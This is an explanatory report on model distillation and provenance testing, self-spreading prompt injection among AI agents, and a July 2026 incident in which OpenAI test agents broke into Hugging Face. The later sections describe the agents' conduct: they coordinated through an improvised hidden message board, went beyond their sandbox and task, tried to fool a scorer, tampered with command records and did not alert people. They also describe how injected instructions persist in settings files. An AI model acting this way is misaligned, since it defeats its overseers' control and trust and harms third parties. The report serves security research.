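The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In September, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use.

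Anthropic competes with these companies and cites distillation as a reason for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its account is specific enough that being wrong would be embarrassing, and other American developers and the security agencies describe the same conduct. Large-scale extraction probably took place, but it remains unknown how much it contributed to any released model.

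The extraction may since have slowed. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%, though it can count only the extraction it detects.

### A model that calls itself Claude

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Users soon circulated a screenshot in which the model introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes the screenshot, the analysis and a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop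 K3.

Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several researchers said there was no evidence for the distillation claims. A model can learn to call itself Claude from conversations posted online, so the name alone does not show that Moonshot collected text directly from Claude.

The official accounts also differ on which model was the teacher. Anthropic's September report connects Moonshot mainly with Claude Opus. The only developer it describes as trying to distil Fable is Zhipu, which eventually gave up. Kratsios may have had other information, but he did not make it public.

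*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of whether K3 had a second character copied from Claude, its alleged teacher. The researchers prompted K3 to act as Claude, but its style and behaviour did not change. They suggest that any Claude material in its training had merged into its ordinary character. K3 did resemble Claude on their safety questions, but so did the other Western frontier models, so the resemblance does not point to Claude in particular.

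In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service could have been testing Claude. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights, which would let testers avoid this problem by running a downloaded copy.

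### Comparing two models' answers

Statistical tests can use much more of a model's behaviour than the name it gives itself. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents one that needs only the models' outputs. After a company fine-tunes or otherwise adapts a model, the new model usually still answers much like the original, and the test relies on this similarity.

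Unrelated models also agree on many answers, so the test needs a baseline. The null hypothesis is that the suspect resembles the source no more than unrelated models do. Suppose the suspect gives the same next word as the source on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest of ten unrelated models does so on 550. If the two true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the suspect's favour would arise by chance about 7 times in 10,000, or 0.07% of the time. Making ten comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so a simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by ten, to 0.5%. The result is still well below that, so the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

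Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on two collections with more than 600 models in total. Of the pairs they flagged, 5–10% were unrelated (a precision of 90–95%), and they missed 10–20% of the derived models (a recall of 80–90%).

An investigator who searched the whole market would probably get a lower precision, because most pairs of models there are unrelated. Suppose a test flags 85% of related pairs and 1% of unrelated ones. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are related, it flags 85 correctly and 9 wrongly, for a precision of about 90%. If only 10 are related, it flags 8 or 9 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged pairs are unrelated.

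The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, whereas K3 has 2.8 trillion, 700 times as many. Distillation between companies may also be harder to detect than fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model starts from its source's weights, while a Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers starts from its own weights, and its model may retain less of Claude's pattern.

A positive result does not reveal the direction of copying. The suspect model may have been derived from the source, the source from the suspect, or both from a third model. For example, two models trained on public collections of ChatGPT conversations could resemble each other even if neither was derived from the other. Release dates can rule out some of these possibilities.

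*Stemma* (2026) is designed for an investigator who controls the source model. The investigator needs the source's logits (the scores it gives to every possible next token) to build a fingerprint, but needs only ordinary text answers from the suspect model. Anthropic could test Qwen against Claude this way, but a journalist could not, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. The method also assumes that the suspect's provider does not know the test questions and has not adapted to them, although a company that expects an accusation has good reason to adapt.

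### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can prepare for this problem by marking its model's text before anyone copies it. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red" at each step, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice the mark, but anyone with the key can check for it by counting the green tokens.

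Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a weak preference for the green tokens the watermark favors. If half the vocabulary is green, a model without this preference should choose green tokens about half the time. Suppose a suspect model writes 10,000 tokens and 5,200 of them are green. The expected number is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the result is four standard deviations too high. Chance alone would produce an excess this large about once in 30,000 tests.

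This calculation requires independent tokens, so the tester must discard repeated phrases to avoid counting the same coincidence many times. When Sander and colleagues had access to the student's weights, they could detect training on watermarked instructions even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The probability of such a result by chance was below one in 100,000.

The tester can therefore calculate a watermark test's false-alarm rate in advance, without a baseline of unrelated models. The test also shows the direction of copying, since only the teacher's text carried the mark. It cannot show intent, because the student's developer may have collected the marked text from public web pages without knowing where it came from.

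Students can also lose the watermark. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a learned watermark fades when a developer fine-tunes the student further on ordinary text. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed it deliberately, either by paraphrasing the training data in a targeted way or by estimating the student's bias towards green tokens and cancelling it as the student generated text. The second method preserved the rest of what the student had learned. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a student was not trained on a developer's outputs, and a developer that did not watermark its outputs at the time cannot use this test at all.

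### What the developers disclose

Investigators would need none of these tests if developers published accurate lineages. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. If a provider has modified another company's general-purpose model, the template requires it to name that model and link to its summary. A separate section requires the provider to state whether it generated synthetic data for training, or had someone else do so, and to identify the models that produced the data.

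If developers completed these two entries honestly, a reader could follow a chain of models from one summary to the next. The entries would not show how much a student model learned from each teacher. Even for the total amount of training text, the template offers only broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

Some training chains are already public in model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. In 2025 the Agentica project released DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematics model whose card lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as its starting point. According to that second model's card, DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from DeepSeek R1. A reader can trace the chain from R1 to the distilled Qwen model to DeepScaleR in a few minutes. All three developers released their models openly and had no reason to hide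 their sources.

Even this chain can't be fully traced to its beginning. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from those models indirectly. They could not identify the OpenAI models or say how much each had contributed. The template's section on synthetic data does not cover text that a developer unknowingly collects from the web.

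Now take a chain that runs from Claude to Qwen 3.6 to a customer-service model that a European company builds by fine-tuning Qwen. If Anthropic's allegation is correct, the first link is real. The reader would probably fail to find either link:

- The European company may have no duty to publish a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.
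- Alibaba would have to name Claude in its own summary, and so admit to using a service that Anthropic does not allow it to use. If it had bought the transcripts, it might list them as data from a third party.
- The names may be too vague. An investigator who suspects a defect in one version of Claude needs to know which version answered, and on what dates.

The middle link is the weakest because readers depend on the company with the most to lose from answering accurately. A regulator could check Alibaba's summary against Anthropic's account records, but someone reading the public summary cannot.

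Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose in general. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, some of which concern synthetic data. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that a developer can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

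### Degradation down the chain

A long chain can also lose information at every step. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained its successor on the model's output, and repeated the process. Later generations produced increasingly poor text. Rare material disappears first because a finite sample contains few or no examples of it for the next model to learn from.

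The simplest example uses a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) instead of a language model. We draw 100 numbers from a curve with variance σ², which measures its spread. We then fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve under which those numbers are most probable. Then we draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the numbers are, on average, slightly closer to it than to the true mean, and the expected variance after one generation is 0.99σ². After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰σ², or about 37% of the original. If the mean has not moved, a value more than two of the original standard deviations from it has gone from a 1-in-22 event to roughly a 1-in-1,000 event.

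The median chain keeps only about 13% of its original variance, which is less than this average because a few chains happen to grow wider and pull the average up. For the same reason, a typical chain still loses variance in the long run even if the fitting formula is corrected to keep the expected variance constant. Its random gains and losses compound, and the losses eventually outweigh the gains.

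Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers normally keep their old data. When the researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, their models did not collapse. In the bell-curve example, the pool contains 200 numbers after one round of additions, 300 after two, and so on. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool, and the expected loss of variance in generation t is 1% divided by t² instead of 1%. Those losses add up to about 1.6%, so the expected variance stays above 98% of the original no matter how many generations follow.

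The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed mathematically that even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. In a position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming forecasts assume conditions that developers can easily avoid. On present evidence, runaway degradation is unlikely for a developer that keeps plenty of human-written data, but training on synthetic data can still produce a worse model than training on the same amount of real data.

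Keeping the original data is harder when a chain of models spans several companies. Alibaba does not have Anthropic's training data, and a company that fine-tunes Qwen has neither Anthropic's nor Alibaba's. Each company can add its own human-written data, but it cannot tell which rare material the earlier models lost. It also cannot easily confirm that text collected from the web is human-written.

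## Self-copying instructions in networks of agents

A model can also pick up a behaviour after training, from the text it works on. Language models receive their instructions and their working material in the same form, so an agent that reads an email or a web page may follow a command contained in it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It normally affects only the agent that reads the text. But if the command also leads that agent to pass the text on, each agent that receives it can do the same, and the command can spread without further action by the attacker.

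Self-copying instructions keep spreading only if agents come across them, follow them and send usable copies to agents that do not yet have them. Memory helps them spread because they can stay in an agent's files until it next contacts another agent.

### The 2024 experiments

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a worm named after one that spread across the early internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that store messages and retrieve them when drafting new ones. An assistant that retrieved an infected message could copy it, along with private information, into the email it was drafting, and the recipient's assistant would then store that email in turn. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five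 generated messages compromised a new assistant. Recipients did not have to click on anything, but their assistants had to store, retrieve and act on mail automatically. Because the test took place in a closed system, it showed that such a worm could work but not that one was circulating.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one started with a self-copying instruction. The instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 20 in the next smallest by turn 6.3. The figures for larger towns imply about 11 turns for 50 agents, so infecting five times as many agents took a little more than twice as long. Growth was almost exponential at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

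This result depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The text spread through the whole town only when it also inflated its own importance rating. Without the inflated rating, GPT-4o rated it 1.94 out of 10 on average, agents recalled other memories instead, and the infection died out after three turns.

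Lee and Tiwari also tested agents that worked in a fixed sequence, as in an office application. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, because the attack stopped at any agent that failed to copy the text. GPT-3.5 was harder to infect than GPT-4o, but mainly because it garbled the instructions or failed to carry them out.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used far larger networks and spread an image instead of text. Its agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can interpret pictures, and each kept an album of pictures it had recently seen. The researchers placed a subtly altered picture in one agent's album, which led that agent to produce a harmful sentence and show the same picture to its next partner. In networks of 256 agents, nearly all had produced the sentence by the 24th round of conversations. Text instructions,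 which the researchers tried for comparison, infected no agents.

In the paper's best-known run, almost all of one million agents became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. But the researchers had placed the picture in 1,024 albums at the start to save computation. By their equation, an outbreak that began with one agent would have needed at least 14 more rounds.

### The infection equation

Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture. In each round, the agents form random pairs in which one asks a question and the other answers, and the picture can pass only from the asker to the answerer. A new case is possible only if the asker carries the picture and the answerer does not, which happens in a share c(1 − c) of pairs. The picture then passes with probability β. There are half as many pairs as agents, so the new cases amount to βc(1 − c)/2 of all agents. Each carrier also loses the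 picture with probability γ, for instance because newer pictures push it out of the album. The change in c per round is therefore:

βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

When very few agents carry the picture, 1 − c is almost 1 and the change is roughly (β/2 − γ)c, so the outbreak grows only if β is greater than 2γ. The factor of 2 appears because a carrier can infect another agent only when it is the asker, which is half the time.

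Suppose β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The infected share c stops changing when β(1 − c)/2 = γ, which gives c = 1 − 2γ/β = 0.75. The network therefore settles at 75% infected, with 7.5% of agents catching the picture in each round and 7.5% losing it. If one agent in a thousand is infected at the start, the equation gives an infected share of 2% after 10 rounds, 26% after 20 and 69% after 30. In a network of a million agents with one first case, the infection follows the same curve only about 23 rounds later. Each early carrier infects 0.4 others per round for an average of ten rounds, so the reproduction number is 4.

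Gu and colleagues distinguish carriers from agents that visibly misbehave. If a carrier misbehaves in a given round with probability α, only a share αc of the agents look infected. With α = 0.6 in the example above, an observer would count 45% when 75% carry the picture. Similarly, in some of their failed attacks, the picture kept spreading rapidly but few agents repeated the harmful sentence exactly.

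An imperfect defence can stop such an outbreak. In the example, cutting β to 0.2 or raising γ to 0.4 would be enough. A weaker defence only slows the spread. In one set of tests, Gu and colleagues shrank the albums from ten pictures to two, so that agents discarded the infected picture sooner. The share infected in the 16th round fell from 78% to 54%, but it still reached 90% by about the 23rd round, five rounds later than before.

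### Newer models and agents with files

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments with recent models. The researchers, who were Anthropic staff and fellows, first had six agents share a coding project. One agent, which could only message the others, started with a text that promoted a cause. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its final notes clearly advocated the cause.

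Harmless causes such as whale conservation spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Text spread little when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass it to the rest.

The second experiment tested whether an infection could survive a restart. Two agents talked briefly, and then the researchers erased everything except the agents' files. Each infected agent then talked to a fresh one, and the process repeated for several steps. The actions the texts told agents to take ranged from writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files.

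The first agent infected 61% of its partners. Later carriers infected 55% if the text was in the settings file that the software loads at the start of every session. They infected only 17% if it was in another file, which carriers often ignored. Most carriers had it in the settings file, so about half of all meetings led to a new infection. At that rate, an outbreak grows if each carrier meets more than two clean agents before it loses the text.

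More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the call for AI supremacy, was about as susceptible to these texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass them on and warned its partner. The researchers had developed the texts mainly against Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so some other models may look more resistant than they are, but they also tried to develop one specifically against Sonnet and failed.

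A short warning in an agent's settings almost completely stopped the spread. The researchers tried more than 150 texts against Haiku agents with the warning, and none got further than the first new agent. Some warned agents convinced infected partners to remove the text, which in the equation both lowers β and raises γ. But the researchers tested only one method of attack against one model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security study of trading agents, cites work in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

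An agent that resists attacks on its own may not resist them in a network. Microsoft found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace. But Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 struggled in the networks it covers, and that single malicious messages spread.

Other researchers have demonstrated spread through agents' files. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an infection that an agent writes into its own configuration file, so that it takes effect every time the agent starts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports automatic spread between different agent frameworks, the software in which agents run. AgentHopper, a demonstration described in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), moved between coding assistants through shared code repositories. Since 2024, some models have become much better at recognising self-copying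 text, while the software around them has given such text more places to persist. In all of these experiments, researchers planted the initial text. Agents can also coordinate without an attacker, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack.

### Where real networks differ from the equation

The equation assumes that agents meet at random. In many real networks, a few hubs have far more contacts than everyone else. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that in scale-free networks, an extreme case of this, the threshold for spread falls towards zero. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents have 2 contacts each and the other ten have 200 each, an average of about 4. In a standard approximation, the threshold is the average number of contacts divided by the average of the squared number of contacts. This network's threshold is about 25 times lower than if every agent had exactly 4 contacts. The hubs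 catch the text early and then pass it to hundreds of others. A defence that reduces transmission without eliminating it could therefore stop the spread among agents that meet at random but fail in a network with hubs.

The equation also assumes that all agents are equally susceptible. If the text can infect only a share s of them, the new cases in each round fall to βc(s − c)/2, and the text spreads only if βs > 2γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the outbreak would die out if at least three-quarters of the agents were immune. But companies often run many copies of one model, so if that model is susceptible, its copies could have their own outbreak even if most agents elsewhere were immune. Mixing models may not help if one attack works on all of them. Gu and colleagues built a network in which half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP. An image designed to work on both models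 infected almost every agent.

Finally, the equation assumes that what spreads stays the same. That is true of a picture that agents forward unchanged, but agents often reword text. In one of *AgentWorm*'s routes, rewording degraded the text and limited how far it spread, although it also made exact-match searches less useful. In some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, the message changed but kept spreading just as well. After passing through several agents, a text promoting American dominance had become a note about dependence on Linux servers. A search for the original claim would have missed the later cases.

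### Moltbook and OpenClaw

The best public place to look for such spread is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It opened in January 2026 for agents that run on OpenClaw, a free program people install on their own computers. Within 72 hours it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced them to only about 17,000 human owners, and that a researcher showed how one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. The same paper cites a count of 506 attempted prompt-injection attacks on the site. The count does not show how many agents obeyed.

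Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts, running to 18 March 2026, for self-copying content that had successfully spread. They removed one large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts, and used keywords to narrow these to roughly 35,000. An AI judge then identified about 2,000 attempts by around 400 accounts to start self-copying content. For each attempt, they looked for later posts with the same links, wording or meaning.

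One text contained a request for agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the request in all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted on the same regular schedule, probably under one person's control, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents followed the request, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did, and the researchers found no sign that these agents had led any others to follow it.

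Crustafarianism, a mock religion, came closest to being an exception. It attracted more independent posts, which continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but fewer than ten of the posts containing its installation instructions came from other agents. The religion was also popular among people, some of whom may have directed their agents to it. Moltbook formally allows people only to watch, but Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that people using bots produced much of the apparently spontaneous behaviour there.

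The laboratory results also suggest that such text does not spread easily on Moltbook. In the researchers' local copy of the site, none of their texts spread through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and they diluted the text when they reposted it. One version spread moderately among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but it relied on an ordinary malicious program to rewrite the agents' settings.

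Some agents on Moltbook are confirmed to have obeyed self-copying text, but there is no confirmed evidence that it spread from agent to agent for long. The search could have missed instructions that didn't contain its keywords, and it did not cover private messages or anything agents did outside Moltbook.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) identifies 521 instances of security weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, all from OpenClaw's users. Self-copying text could exploit such weaknesses, but this count, like the evidence above, does not show whether it has.

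Moltbook could also have a common-cause failure that looks like contagion. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the site's agents download a file of instructions from its server every 30 minutes and follow it. If someone altered that file, thousands of agents could change their behaviour within half an hour without exchanging a message. The remedy would be to repair the file rather than separate the agents.

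### Rebuilding a chain across companies

Suppose company A's agent reads an infected web page and posts the text on a platform. Company B's agent reads the post and saves the text to its settings. The next day it messages company C's agent, which deletes a customer's files. To establish that this was a single chain, an investigator would need most of these records:

| Record | What it would settle | Who holds it |
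|---|---|---|
| Posts and messages, with times and accounts | Who sent the text to whom | The platform, or the two companies if they communicated directly |
| Everything each agent read | Whether the agent had the text before it changed its behaviour | The company that runs the agent |
| Old versions of memory and settings files | When the text arrived, and whether it survived a restart | The company that runs the agent |
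| Model versions, instructions and actions | What the agent did, and whether a shared model could explain it | The company that runs the agent, and in part the model's developer |
| The owner of each account | Whether several agents belong to one person | The platform, if it checks |
| Instructions that the platform sends to all agents | Whether there was a common source | The platform |

The public can usually see only some of the posts. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), for example, relies entirely on an archive of public data. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that Moltbook itself cannot see its agents' settings, because these are on their owners' machines. Even the owners may not be able to tell which post infected an agent, because its memory files do not usually contain a full history of what it has read. A company that wants to trace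 an infection has to keep a separate log of what its agents read. It also has to save old versions of the agents' files, because an agent that removes the copied instructions from its settings also removes the evidence that it carried them.

The order in which agents post can also differ from the order in which they were infected. An agent that checks the platform on a schedule may read a message long after it appeared, and an agent infected early may post late. Investigators therefore need to know when each agent read the text as well as when it posted it. They also need to match accounts on the platform to agents in the companies' logs, which would be easier if agents had permanent identifiers.

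Whether anyone can combine these records depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish environments where organisations have agreed on common rules from open ones that no central authority governs. Common rules could require A, B and C to keep compatible logs and share them after an incident. In an open environment, C can only ask the others for their logs. B's records matter most because they connect the other two companies. But B's agent only passed the text on and nothing went wrong at B, so B has no reason to look for the text and may delete its logs before anyone asks for them.

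## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: 1,200 agents and a shared message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. They had found one another through a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and hundreds of them joined in. OpenAI kept records of most of what the agents read, wrote and did, and let outsiders examine much of it, whereas researchers studying Moltbook could see only public posts.

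On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on events from April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

### Notes in the package store

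OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with little or no internet access. The agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages. Many agents used the same login. Each worked in its own sandbox, but other agents could find whatever it left in Artifactory.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. The shared login already let them write files, so they did not have to hack anything. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. An OpenAI team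 noticed some of this activity around the same time.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual network scanning. They traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a way to reach other machines. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

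Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. The next day, staff shut it down after discovering that agents had taken it over. By 6 July they had started a rebuilt copy, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights. The new copy started empty, so the old messages were gone. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of the board or its significance. Despite the repairs, agents could still see traces of one another in the new store. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

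### The second board and the break-in

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on a version of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against hacking switched off.

On 8 July, one agent discovered that it could create folders in the rebuilt store and noticed that other agents were using the store too. After about seven hours it had concluded that its task was impossible. At around 23:00 UTC it started a message board by creating a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages as folder names. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01, but that may have been one of the founder's test folders. By about 17:00, other agents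 had used a different method to start a smaller board, which the founder did not know about.

Within hours, agents on the new board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool that check. Some agents got this belief from the research paper on ExploitGym and others from the board. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check. As with the AI Village's imaginary mailing list, a false belief directed the work of the whole group.

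They came to Hugging Face mainly in search of clues about the scorer. The two reports together give this sequence, with times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | The board's founder finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asks other agents for login details |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent posts 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally left in a public dataset |
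| 11 July, 04:38 | The same agent uploads a dataset that makes a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Credentials for Hugging Face's own systems appear on the board |
| 11 July, about 06:00 | The share of agents taking part begins to climb rapidly |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
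| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The count starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. Hugging Face said most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026).

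No one has explained why so many agents stopped on 12 July. Those that stopped included all 11 that an AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. The attack lost most of its participants before Hugging Face shut it out, so no one can tell how far it would have gone if those agents had kept running.

### How the two companies made the connection

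On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, wanting to know whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, about activity inside the company's own network. At first, nothing connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff searched an outside account where the agents had been storing files and found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

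The discovery came 23 days after the alert of 27 June. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not the message board that OpenAI had, and OpenAI had not recognised the intrusion. The two companies connected the board to the intrusion by comparing specific credentials, account names and addresses. A general statement that an AI agent had attacked someone would not have been enough to connect them.

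The public account was also incomplete. When Hugging Face released a detailed technical timeline in late July, Willison noted that OpenAI had still not explained how its agents escaped the sandbox.

OpenAI now has a system that monitors agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour. The company estimates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate assumes that staff would have acted on the warning, but in June they received a warning and let the test continue.

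### Recruitment through messages

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents joined without being ordered to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined on the morning of 11 July. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as hoping to find solutions or other agents' past attempts. It labelled only 25 as following a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

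The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another concluded that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

Some agents also agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own chances of success. An agent that coordinated much of the early work appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left. The recruiters asked them, for example, to disable the program they were supposed to break into, so that others could learn whether the system would load an easier one instead. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others.

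The record is detailed enough to distinguish copying from independent invention in some cases. When the board became crowded, one agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. A third mailbox appeared several hours after that, and within seven minutes another agent had inspected it and written that it would adopt the convention. That agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries. If investigators had only counted mailboxes, they could have mistaken the second for a copy of the first.

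A method of making the record of a command differ from what the command had done spread in a similar way. At least three agents seem to have worked out how to do this independently, but few others adopted their methods. Then, on the afternoon of 9 July, an agent posted a reusable version. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had tampered with their records. The investigators suspect that the practice spread because the method was now ready to reuse, although errors in their reconstructed times could also have put the discoveries in the wrong order.

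### Why the share who joined is more informative

Wijk and colleagues looked separately at 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, a more informative figure than a reproduction number would be.

Calculating a reproduction number means assuming that each new case comes from one earlier case. But on the board, one post could reach hundreds of agents, and an agent could read many posts before it joined. As with the ten refund failures, tracing all 700 participants back to one first agent would give a reproduction number just under one, no matter how the behaviour spread. The number of new cases also depended on how many agents OpenAI launched and how long it let them run.

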